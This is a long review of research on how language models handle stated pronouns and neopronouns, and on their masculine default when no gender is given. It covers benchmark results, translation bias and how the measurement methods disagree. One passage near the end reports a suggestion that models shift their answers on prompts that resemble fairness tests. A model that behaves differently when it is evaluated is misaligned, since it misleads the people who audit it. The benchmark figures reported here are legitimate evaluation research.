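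The test covers 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. Each set has five forms, such as "they", "them", "their", "theirs" and "themself". The researchers wrote ten passages for each form and filled them with 500 American names (300 unisex, 100 female and 100 male). They also stated the pronouns in different ways, which brought the total to 3.8 million test items.

The study tested 19 models with between 60 million and 7.1 billion parameters, none of them a chatbot. For each gap, it compared the 11 pronouns in the right form and took the one the model rated most likely as the answer. On average, the models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Picking at random would be right about 9% of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns. Accuracy on neopronouns ranged from 1.0% for "vi" to 18.1%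 for "thon", with "xe" at 14.1%.

Accuracy for "they" varied widely around the average. In OPT, a family of open models from Meta, it rose from 21.2% with 350 million parameters to 94.2% with 6.7 billion. Meta's first LLaMA model reached 92.5%, but GPT-J, which is about the same size, reached only 33.4%. Some models could already handle singular "they" in 2023, but the same OPT and LLaMA models got neopronouns right less than 17% of the time.

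Accuracy also depended on how an item stated the pronouns. Putting them in brackets after the name, instead of in a separate sentence, raised accuracy from 69.5% to 82.2% for "he" and "she" and from 27.4% to 40.9% for "they", but lowered it from 9.5% to 5.9% for neopronouns. Listing all five forms instead of two raised accuracy on neopronouns from 4.8% to 9.4%, presumably because the model doesn't have to infer "xyr" from "xe" and "xem" when the item includes it.

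### When the name doesn't fit the pronoun

A person's name often outweighed the pronoun that the text had just given for them:

| Type of name | Correct when the text states "he" | Correct for "she" | Correct for "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 92.1% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Female | 34.7% | 91.4% | 27.3% |
| Unisex | 83.3% | 81.9% | 38.3% |

The overall score for "he" and "she" is fairly high partly because most of the names in the test were unisex. For a trans man who still goes by Katherine, the relevant score is 34.7%, so the models would misgender him about two times in three.

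Models got neopronouns right most often for names such as Freedom, Harvest and Germany, and least often for names such as Katherine and Deborah. Hossain and colleagues think the models had memorised which pronouns usually go with which names. A word like "Germany" mostly refers to a place, so it would have weaker links to "he" or "she".

The researchers also put solved examples before the question. These used different names and pronouns from the question, so a model could learn the task from them but couldn't copy the answer. LLaMA's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% with no examples to 51.6% with two and 64.7% with 20, the best result in the study. GPT-J and OPT did best with six examples, at 45.4% and 38.8%, and got worse with more.

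Putting two examples in the prompt, however, lowered accuracy on "they" from 94.2% to 69.2% in OPT and from 92.5% to 66.1% in LLaMA. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unclear how this method would help in practice. Few people would put 20 grammar exercises before a request for a reference letter.

### Letting the model write freely

People usually ask chatbots to write text rather than fill in blanks, so in *I'm fully who I am*, Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) had models continue a passage and checked which pronouns the models used. They based their test, TANGO, on surveys in which trans and non-binary people reported everyday sources of stress, including misgendering, as well as rejection and threats after they disclosed their gender.

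The team took its sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a collaborative website about non-binary people, and varied the names and pronouns. A typical prompt is "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film." The 2,880 prompts cover "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey" and "fae". A simple program compares the first pronoun in the model's continuation with the one in the prompt.

Paid raters also judged 1,200 of the texts, with three raters for each. At first the raters misjudged neopronouns 45% of the time, and a short lesson reduced this to 17%. The human ratings therefore contain errors too. The program agreed with the raters on 85% to 95% of texts, depending on the model.

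According to the raters, GPT-2 kept to the right pronoun 82% of the time for "he" and "she", 46% for "they" and 10% for neopronouns. GPT-Neo's figures were 84%, 37% and 17%. OPT seemed much better at neopronouns, at 61%, but it often repeated the prompt, including the pronoun. ChatGPT, then newly released, did better than all three, with 96% for "he" and "she", 95% for "they" and 74% for neopronouns.

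The three older models kept to singular "they" more often when the prompt described someone, as in "the cellist in my orchestra", than when it gave a name. In one model the rate rose from 22% to 67%, though in another it hardly changed. People also read singular "they" more easily when it refers to a stranger. The models' pattern is bad for people who use "they", because a request to a chatbot about a friend or colleague will usually include the person's name.

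The program is lenient because it checks only the first pronoun. A text that starts with "xe" and later switches to "he" still counts as correct. The section on measurement covers whether free writing and gap-filling rank models the same way.

A second set of 1.4 million prompts tested how models continue a text after it discloses someone's gender, as in "Sam is transgender". On average, the continuations were most toxic when the person was trans or non-binary. Some of this difference may come from the toxicity classifier, since such classifiers overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences about minorities.

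### The chatbots of mid-2025

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave an extended version of Hossain's test to five newer models. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all in the versions available in July 2025.

The first figure in each cell below is accuracy without worked examples, and the second is accuracy with them. The last column is the average of the study's results for the eight neopronouns.

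| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% → 93.3% | 95.2% → 95.9% | 98.2% → 99.4% | 96.8% → 97.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% → 86.4% | 94.1% → 89.0% | 99.1% → 96.3% | 97.8% → 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% → 80.3% | 86.4% → 85.1% | 94.2% → 98.4% | 73.9% → 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% → 76.3% | 88.8% → 80.6% | 64.4% → 79.4% | 61.8% → 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% → 77.9% | 15.7% → 83.6% | 24.0% → 99.7% | 30.7% → 89.1% |

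GPT-4o and Claude handled neopronouns at least as well as "he" and "she". Claude got "xe" right every time but got "he" wrong in about one item in ten. Worked examples improved every model's accuracy on neopronouns but lowered accuracy on "he" in four of the five, although Tang and colleagues write that the examples improved every model.

DeepSeek's accuracy on "she" rose from 15.7% without examples to 83.6% with a few, so without them it was probably often giving its answer in a form the scoring didn't accept. The researchers suggest that English may have made up less of its training text, but this is less likely to explain the low score, because a model that writes fluent English knows the word "she".

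The Qwen models had most trouble with the less common forms. Across all the pronouns, Qwen2.5 was right 98.7% of the time when the gap needed a subject form such as "xe", but only 57.2% when it needed a reflexive such as "xemself". Qwen-Turbo was right 91.2% of the time on subject forms, but only 34.2% on forms such as "xyrs". A model might therefore get the pronoun right in a short reply but make mistakes in a longer one, which is more likely to need the less common forms.

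The rise in neopronoun accuracy from 7.7% to about 97% overstates how much changed between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 figure is an average over small models that weren't chatbots, and ChatGPT already scored 74% in TANGO that year. Hossain and colleagues also published their test items in 2023, so some may be in newer models' training data. Even so, a gain this large across eight neopronouns is hard to explain without real improvement.

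### Inferring gender from a pronoun

Tang and colleagues added a task that reverses the usual one. The model reads a short text such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and says whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. The researchers count "non-binary" as correct for any neopronoun, "male" for "he" and "female" for "she". The 19,800 items combine these pronouns with male, female and neutral names. Judging by the item counts, the neopronoun group also includes "they".

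GPT-4o gave the expected answer 99.2% of the time, DeepSeek 95.1%, Claude 91.4%, Qwen2.5 88.9% and Qwen-Turbo 85.3%. Most of the errors came from particular combinations of name and pronoun. When the text used "he", Claude answered "male" for 98.5% of people with male names but only 41.7% of those with female names. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 98.3% and 52.8%. DeepSeek answered "non-binary" for 99.5% of people with female names who used a neopronoun, but for only 70.1% of those with male names.

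The answer key is questionable because, as Hossain and colleagues warn in the original study, pronouns don't determine gender. The task also has no option for "can't tell". If someone called Abigail uses "he", "non-binary" is a reasonable guess, but the scoring treats it as no better than "female". Developers therefore shouldn't aim for a perfect score on this task.

If the pronoun stays the same and changing the name changes the answer, the model is using the name as evidence of gender. This could explain why Claude did worse with "he" than with "xe" in the main test, if many of the errors involved female names.

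### Adding a second person

Most real texts mention more than one person. Gautam and colleagues built a test called RUFF to measure how this affects a model's use of pronouns. In one item, the first sentence mentions an accountant and uses "her" to refer to the accountant's full stomach. The last sentence includes the phrase "___ charges for preparing tax returns", where the correct answer is "her". The researchers could insert up to five sentences between these two about a taxpayer who uses a different pronoun.

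The test has over 5 million items about people in 60 jobs and uses the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe". Two people each filled in 600 gaps and got 99.8% right. Their few errors seemed to be slips. Choosing at random among the four pronouns would be right 25% of the time.

The researchers tested 37 models with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. With no sentences about another person in the text, the best model used the stated pronoun 95% of the time. Adding one such sentence cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time.

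Some much smaller models did far better. MosaicBERT, with 137 million parameters, still scored 87% after five extra sentences. Like BERT, it fills in blanks using the text on both sides, which may help it connect the two mentions of the accountant. Llama 2 reads from left to right, as chatbots do, and the researchers suspect that training to predict the next word makes such models prone to repeating whatever came last. Trinley and colleagues later found evidence of this tendency inside similar models.

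Models were most accurate with "he", then "she", and did worse with "they" and "xe". The larger left-to-right models did better with "xe" than with singular "they", possibly because "they" is usually plural in training text, while "xe" has no competing use as a pronoun. The researchers point out that people also find singular "they" harder to process when it refers to a specific person.

In RUFF, the correct pronoun is always the first one in the passage, so a program that repeated the first pronoun would score 100%. The models failed despite this shortcut, and they might do worse if the passage mentioned the other person first.

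It is unclear whether the best chatbots have the same weakness. The researchers did not test models available only through a company's servers, to keep the test items out of future training data. GPT-4o's and Claude's high scores come from passages about one person, so they don't show how either model would handle a passage about two people, such as the accountant and the taxpayer.

### Reasoning models

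Llama 2's chat versions and Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, also lost accuracy as the researchers added sentences. Asking the largest Flan-T5 model to think step by step made its answers worse.

Gautam's 2026 study tested models that DeepSeek had trained to reason in this way. They improved by 31% overall across six tests. In three of these, drawn from Hossain's items and from RUFF, the model fills a gap with a stated pronoun, and in the other three it identifies whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on the gap-filling tests, probably because they take more steps. The model has to work out whom the gap refers to, recall that person's pronouns and pick the right form. Adding one sentence about another person still lowered accuracy.

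Training on reasoning may not be the best way to fix this. Gautam also tested Qwen models with ordinary instruction training, which helped more with stated pronouns than DeepSeek's training did.

A model can also misgender someone in its reasoning and still answer correctly. In one item, Keith uses co/co/cos/coself. The model guessed that "co" meant a couple of people and called Keith "he" while working through the problem, then gave the correct answer, "co". This counts as a success in the scoring, but a user who can read the reasoning would see the wrong pronoun. In other cases, models assumed a neopronoun was a typo.

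### How German changes the task

German articles and nouns usually show gender, unlike English nouns such as "vet". "Der Tierarzt" is a male vet and "die Tierärztin" a female one. Mewes and colleagues adapted RUFF to German in a test called GRUFF, which also includes two gender-neutral systems. The main results pair one system, "de Tierarzte", with the neopronoun "en" and the other, "dier Tierarzt\*in", with "xier".

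German also has more case forms. "Er" (he) becomes "ihn" as a direct object and "ihm" as an indirect object, while "xier" becomes "xien" and "xiem". Possessives change to match the thing owned as well as the owner. The researchers used only feminine nouns for the things owned, so that every possessive would end in "-e".

All this marking makes part of the task easier. Even when no earlier sentence gave a pronoun, the models almost always chose "er" after a masculine noun and "sie" (she) after a feminine one. After a gender-neutral noun, they almost never chose a neopronoun unless an earlier sentence had used it. A model may therefore score high on "er" or "sie" more by matching the noun's gender than by keeping track of someone's stated pronoun.

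Mentioning a second person still reduced accuracy substantially, and 57% to 95% of the errors repeated that person's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of extra sentences. Averaged over passages with zero to five extra sentences, accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie". This difference wasn't statistically significant, whereas the English models did clearly better with "he" than with "she". The researchers think that repeated gender marking helps both German pronouns equally. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between grammatical cases.

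Every sentence in the test supplies the article and noun, so the model only has to choose the pronoun. A chatbot writing freely about a non-binary vet would have to choose all three, and "die Tierärztin" could misgender that person before any pronoun appeared. The test also leaves out German speakers who use "dey" or no pronoun.

### Which models the tests cover

The table puts the main results together. The tasks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable between rows.

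| Study | Year | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 2023 | 19 models, up to 7.1 billion parameters | Choose the stated pronoun, one person | he/she 75.9%, they 34.2%, neopronouns 7.7% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | 2023 | ChatGPT | Continue a text, one person | he/she 96%, they 95%, neopronouns 74% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 2024 | 37 models, up to 70 billion parameters | Reuse a pronoun after a sentence about someone else | 34 points lower than without the sentence |
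| Tang and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet | Fill in the stated pronoun, one person | he/she 90–96%, they 98–99%, neopronouns 97–98% |
| Tang and colleagues | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen models | Same, without worked examples | he/she 16–89%, they 24–94%, neopronouns 31–74% |
| Gautam | 2026 | Six reasoning models, up to 70 billion parameters | Six tests of using and understanding pronouns | 31% better than the original models, slightly above chance |
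| Mewes and colleagues | 2026 | Seven models, up to 70 billion parameters | Reuse a German pronoun, one or two people | er 67%, sie 63%, xier 67%, en 23% |

None of these studies, even those published in 2026, tested a model released that year. They don't directly measure how the current versions of ChatGPT and Claude perform, and none tested any version of Google's Gemini. The most useful next step would be to test current chatbots on passages about two people, because older models failed on these even when they did well on passages about one person.

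## What gender do models assume when none is stated?

When no gender is stated, models often assume one, usually a masculine one unless a stereotype suggests a feminine one. For example, a user might ask for a reference letter and give only a name and a job. In English, the chatbot can write "they" or avoid pronouns. In Spanish or French, it usually has to choose a masculine or feminine word for the job.

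### Adding a gender while rewriting

People often ask chatbots to summarise or rewrite a text, such as an email about a colleague. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides 640 English texts for testing whether a person's gender stays the same when a model summarises or rewrites them. One hundred people from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts, most of which are messages, emails or notes. They average 66 words, while many earlier tests used single sentences.

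Each text introduces its main person by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs.", or a kinship term such as "husband". That word is stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The text then refers to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun.

A rewrite counts as an error if it adds a "he" or "she" that the original didn't have, or changes a gendered word to a different gender. Using "they" or no pronoun never counts as an error, although the researchers acknowledge that "they" can misgender someone who uses "she".

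In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite texts about people in only two ways, as journalism and to be funnier. When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time. Errors were common when it used "they" or no pronoun, especially with titles and kinship terms. The models added pronouns that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For people with neutral descriptions, such as "healthcare worker", they used "he" more often than "she".

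In one text, a social worker visits to discuss money for adapting a grandmother's house. Nothing in the text indicates the social worker's gender, but Gemini's humorous version calls the social worker "the nice lady" and refers to "her presence". Another text refers to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout. GPT-4o changed this to "she" when it rephrased the text but kept "they" in a passage it quoted word for word.

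The low error rate for "he" and "she" is partly due to easy test cases. The researchers left out names, titles and kinship terms that clash with the pronoun, such as a "mom" who uses "he", because the writers found them confusing. Only 40 of the 640 texts use "he" or "she" in a way that goes against a stereotype, and all 40 involve occupations, such as a firefighter who uses "she". The test therefore provides little evidence about how models refer to a trans man who still goes by Katherine, the kind of person older models misgendered most.

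The high rate for titles and kinship terms may also overstate misgendering. If a text mentions someone's husband and uses no pronoun, most human editors would write "he" too, but the scoring seems to count that as an error. Changing Mrs. Thompson's "they" to "she" is a clearer error, because the writer had already chosen a pronoun.

Some errors affected other people in the texts, including the writers. GPT-4o turned Eli, who cooks dinner for "the husband", into a woman, presumably because it linked having a husband with being a woman. Someone who gave no gender when describing being caught hunting on park land became a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. Gemini also misread singular "they" as a plural, turning one roofer into "these guys". Such cases made up 2.2% of the data.

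### How neutral wording can hide a masculine default

Models can avoid these guesses by using neutral wording, but they do so unevenly. In a few of the rewritten texts, models replaced "he" or "his" with a neutral word when describing a florist or hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the pronoun went against the stereotype for the job, or when the job had no strong stereotype.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, looked for a similar imbalance in stories about talking animals. They presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for a continuation of up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and ran each combination 50 times,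 for a total of 23,800 stories.

The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, the model wrote "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig". The table compares the models with 1,327 people who completed a nearly identical story. The last column, calculated from the study's percentages, leaves out the neutral stories.

| Author | Neutral | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
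|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Mistral's model avoided gender in 72% of its 4,200 stories. Only nine of the 4,200 had a female main character, and all nine were cats. The model would still rank second best of the six in an audit that counted only how often a model assigned a gender.

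The models also avoided gender most for the animals that people were relatively likely to make female. People made cats female more often than any other animal. In stories set at a river, the only destination in the human survey, the models avoided gender for 89% of cats, while people did so for 53%. For dogs, the models avoided it 36% of the time and people 43%.

Neutral wording can hide a masculine default, but it can't be the only reason for one as strong as the default in these models. Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral wording may make gender bias worse, because female characters almost vanish while male ones remain. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral wording less often than people did and still produced almost no female animals. Olmo 3 used it most, yet its balance of male and female characters was the closest to the human one. If the models had started with the human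 balance and made male and female animals neutral at the same rate, about 11% of all the animals would have been female.

The gap between models and people is also smaller than reported. The reported figure, that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, compares model stories set in four places with human stories set only at the river. For the river alone, the figures are 2.8% for models and 13.4% for people, a factor of nearly five. The people were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, and may not be typical.

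Neutral wording rarely led to non-binary characters either. About 3% of the human answers used "they" for the animal, according to the researchers' own university (University of Washington, 2026). The models did so in only two stories. "It" is ordinary for an animal but insulting for most people, so a model might well choose a different pronoun in a story about humans.

### Translating from languages without "he" and "she"

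Translation can create the same problem. Bengali has no separate words for "he" and "she", so a Bengali sentence can say that someone is a doctor without indicating their gender. An English translation can preserve this by using "they", but a system that picks "he" adds a gender that the original didn't specify.

In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT translate sentences with no stated gender about 50 occupations into English on ten days. It always used "he" for 29 occupations, including doctor and engineer, "she" for 11, including nurse and hairdresser, and "he/she" for six. The pronoun varied for the other four. When translating from Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish, it used "he" for 35 to 39 of the 50 occupations, depending on the language. None of the English translations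 used "they".

When ChatGPT translated Bengali into English, its choice of pronoun could depend more on what the person did than on their job. It normally called a doctor "he", but called a doctor who cooked before going to work "she". It also mistranslated "They are a doctor" into Bengali, turning the singular "they" into a plural pronoun every time, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

Later tests show that the masculine default persisted. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) found that Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones in sentences about leadership and professional success. The systems also scored close to zero when the right answer was neutral, but that result is less useful because the answer key used "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy", which few English speakers would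 write.

Basque has no gendered pronouns or grammatical gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, translated 1,827 Basque sentences about people's jobs into Spanish and French. All of them favoured masculine forms.

The researchers then compared the translations with employment statistics from the Basque Country. Their score for masculine bias works like this:

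Score = (masculine share of translations ÷ men's share of workers) − 1

A score of 0 means that masculine forms are as common as men are in the job, and a score of 1 means they are twice as common. In Spanish, housekeepers scored an average of 23.4 across all the systems, so masculine forms were about 24 times as common as men are in the job. Since 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, roughly 85% of the translations were masculine. The scores aren't exact. Cashiers scored 6.9, but 13.2% of them are men, so a system that always chose the masculine would score only 6.6.

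The gender balance of the systems' translations partly reflected that of the workforce. The correlation between the two reached 0.49 for GPT-5 in Spanish but was only 0.19 for Claude. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine more often than the statistics would predict, and the excess was small.

Grammar explains part of this. Spanish and French traditionally use the masculine for someone whose gender is unknown, so a masculine noun for an unknown housekeeper isn't quite the same as "he" in English. A reader can still take it to mean a man, and if a woman's description of herself goes through the system, the output may describe her as a man. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same tendency in translation from English, where language models rendered people of unstated gender as men far more often than as women.

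### Do models repeat the frequencies in their data?

Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in the main training corpora, so the simplest explanation is that models reproduce the patterns in their training text. To test this word by word, researchers need a model whose training text they can search. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, chose small systems that translate spoken English into written Spanish, French or Italian and were trained on a single public dataset.

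The researchers studied words that describe the speaker. In "I have become a student", for example, the Italian for "become" is "diventato" for a man and "diventata" for a woman. English doesn't mark the difference, but the recording contains the speaker's voice. For each pair of words, they calculated how common the masculine form was in the training text and how strongly the model preferred it:

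Prevalence = N(m) / (N(m) + N(f))

Preference = P(m) / (P(m) + P(f))

N(m) and N(f) are the counts of the masculine and feminine forms in the training text, and P(m) and P(f) are the probabilities the model gives those forms. The masculine form had an average prevalence of about 0.7.

Conti and colleagues' main model, a Transformer, produced 501 feminine words across the three languages, and 443 of them were less common than their masculine counterparts. A model that simply chose the more common form of each word would rarely do this. The Transformer's masculine words were usually the more common form, as a general masculine skew would predict. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a broad preference for the masculine rather than a separate preference for each word.

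To isolate the model's preference for masculine forms, researchers replaced the information from the recording with zeros, leaving the model only its knowledge of the written language. The Transformer's average preference for these forms was then 0.74 to 0.81, higher than their prevalence in the training text. The masculine "diventato" ("become") makes up 57% of the uses of its pair in that text, but the model gave it 85% without sound. With the recording restored, it gave the feminine "diventata" 99%.

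Even with the speaker's voice, the Transformer chose the right form more often for masculine words (91% to 94%) than for feminine ones (77% to 81%). Masking the most relevant parts of the recording flipped 61% of its feminine choices in Spanish but only 19% of its masculine ones. The model therefore depended on strong evidence from the voice to choose feminine forms, but often chose masculine forms without it.

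These results are weaker evidence against the data explanation than they may seem, because the training data includes recordings of women whose words have feminine translations. A model can learn from those examples to associate a certain kind of voice with feminine endings, so it can still be following its data when it correctly chooses a form that is rare overall. Relying on voice can misgender a trans woman with a deep voice, and the researchers don't recommend inferring gender from voices.

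The study also tested Conformers, a second type of model trained on the same dataset. Without sound, their preference for masculine forms was 0.63 to 0.64, lower than in the training text, while the Transformer's was higher than in the text. The text alone therefore can't explain how strong the default becomes. The Conformers were nevertheless worse at using the voice, and got only 39% to 50% of feminine words right. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Transformer learned several languages together and each Conformer learned one.

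### The same training text, different pronouns

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison possible in *SEQ VS SEQ* by training Ettin, a family of paired models, with both models in each pair trained on the same text. In each pair, the encoder was trained to fill in blanks, like BERT, and the decoder to predict the next word, like a chatbot. The pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters.

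The researchers gave the models sentences about people in various occupations, with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female cases, and recorded whether each model preferred a male, female or neutral pronoun. Both encoder and decoder models favoured male pronouns, the decoders slightly more. The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders.

Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. But the models in each pair also differ in the direction they read, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The researchers also tested the models differently, having the encoders fill in a blank but comparing the probabilities of whole sentences for the decoders.

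Comparing decoders of different sizes avoids those problems, because they were trained on the same text with the same objective and given the same test. They differed mainly in size and a few training settings. The larger decoders chose male pronouns less often and female pronouns more often. All of these models are far smaller than a current chatbot, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

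Later training can also shift the default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) compares TowerBase, a language model adapted for translation, with TowerInstruct, a version trained further to follow instructions. When a sentence gave no clue to someone's gender, TowerBase used a masculine form about 85% of the time, while TowerInstruct used a feminine one about 25% of the time. This is evidence against blaming the pretraining corpus alone, but data could still be the cause, because the extra training also uses text.

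Developers may have concentrated on occupations when they tried to correct such defaults. In ProText, the models made the fewest errors with occupations, which many earlier bias tests had covered, and Kotek and colleagues suspect that existing corrections don't extend to other words. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them. Olmo 3 fits this idea. Gadhia and colleagues found that its post-training made it more likely to portray workers of unspecified gender as women. Most of the animals it gendered were still male, however. Neither Kotek's team nor Finkley's had access to companies' training methods, so this explanation remains a guess.

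Biased data is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the masculine default, though it is probably a large part of it. The training text in the speech study leaned masculine, and so did the models trained on it. None of these studies trained a model on balanced text to see whether the default would disappear. They show that models trained on the same text can differ in how often they write "she", so a count of pronouns in a corpus can't predict what a particular chatbot will assume about Sam.

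## Do different ways of measuring misgendering agree?

Different ways of measuring misgendering often disagree. Researchers mainly either compare the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of pronouns or let the model write freely. In a direct comparison, the two methods gave conflicting results for about a fifth of the test items. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error, so the same reply can pass one test and fail another.

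### Filling a gap and writing freely

In a probability-based test, researchers write a sentence with a gap, fill the gap with each pronoun from a fixed list, and check which version the model rates as most probable. In a generation-based test, the model continues a text, and a person or a program checks the pronouns. Hossain's MISGENDERED and Gautam's RUFF are probability-based, while Ovalle's TANGO is generation-based.

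A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other on the same item. Suppose the text says that Sam uses xe/xem/xyr and continues "Sam was tired, so". The model gives these invented probabilities to the next word:

| xe | he | they | she | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The model passes the gap test because "xe" is the most probable of the four pronouns. If it writes freely by drawing words at random with these probabilities, it continues with "xe" 30% of the time and with a wrong pronoun 55% of the time. The other 15% of the time, it continues without a pronoun for Sam, as in "the manager sent everyone home".

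Conversely, a model that always repeats "Sam" instead of using a pronoun never uses a wrong one in free writing, but it can still fail a gap test, where it has to choose a pronoun.

### Running both tests on the same items

In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted all three datasets so that they could run both methods on each. They tested the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe" on six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families.

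They turned gap items into writing tasks in two ways. In one item, Reise uses the pronoun "xe", and the last sentence is "___ rarely showed any emotion." The first version stops before the gap and lets the model continue freely. The second fills the gap with "Xe", keeps the rest of the sentence and lets the model continue from there, which tests whether it keeps using a pronoun it has just seen used correctly.

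For TANGO, the researchers worked in the other direction, turning text a model had generated into a fill-in-the-gap test. One prompt refers to an actor called Jaime as "they", and a model continued with a sentence about what "she" played in 2017. The researchers cut the continuation so that it had only one pronoun, then replaced that pronoun with a gap, and the model had to choose a pronoun for its own sentence.

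The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of those with "xe". This fairly high agreement could be due to chance, since two tests can often agree by chance if a model usually does well on both. If a model passed 90% of the gap items and 85% of the writing items, and the results were unrelated, the methods would agree on 78% of items (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15).

To allow for this, Subramonian and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each model and pronoun, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For MISGENDERED, the correlations between the gap test and the version that stops before the gap ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, and only two of the 23 were clearly above zero. A model's success on a gap item was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would use the right pronoun when it wrote freely from the same text. The results for RUFF were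 similar.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from randomness in the models' writing. The researchers had each model write five continuations per item but used only the first in this comparison. The five often differed, most of all for "xe", so two runs of the same writing test would also disagree on some items. Correlations are also unreliable when a model makes few errors. The larger Mixtral model got every "xe" item right in the gap test, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation.

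The two methods also disagreed about whole models, so a ranking of models by one method may not hold for the other. Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the method that matches how people will use the model. A gap test suits software that ranks ready-made sentences, while free writing is closer to what a chatbot does.

### What the automatic count missed

The writing tests used TANGO's automatic check, which looks only at the first pronoun in the continuation. Subramonian and colleagues also had people read 2,400 of the continuations, and the readers found behaviour that the check can't detect.

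Some texts avoided pronouns. Others added gendered words, which can misgender someone even if every pronoun is right, as when a text uses "xe" for Sam but calls Sam an actress. Some texts discussed pronouns instead of using them for the person. The first pronoun can also refer to someone else, so the program may report a false error or miss a real one.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses TANGO's prompts but measures the share of third-person pronouns in a continuation that don't match the stated one. If a text calls Sam "xe" once and then "he" nine times, this rule gives a misgendering rate of 90%, while the first-pronoun rule counts the text as correct. But if a letter correctly calls Sam "xe" and Sam's manager "she", the newer rule appears to count every "she" as an error.

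### Small changes in wording

Test results can also depend on how researchers word the prompt. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about physical features, such as a moustache or long hair, and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The researchers varied whether the prompt mentioned gender, and whether it was an instruction or question, as is often the case in tests, or just the start of a sentence.

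They measured the difference between two versions as

Shift = ½ × Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

P₁(g) and P₂(g) are the shares that pronoun *g* receives under the two wordings. If the shares of "he", "she" and "they" change from 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the shift is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, because 40% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they".

For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. When the researchers reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, the scores changed and sometimes showed the opposite bias.

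Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned from their training data how to respond to text that resembles a fairness test, though they don't claim that the models know they are being tested. Some of the shift may have a simpler cause, which is that the wordings are different questions. In one version, the model is asked for the first word that comes to mind, which few people would answer with a pronoun. In another, it is asked for the first "gendered pronoun".

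These prompts left the person's gender open, so they show how wording affects the gender a model assumes, rather than its use of stated pronouns. Wording could plausibly have a similar effect in MISGENDERED, where each item includes the person's pronouns just before the blank. A user who mentions Sam's pronoun once in a long email gives the model a much weaker reminder.

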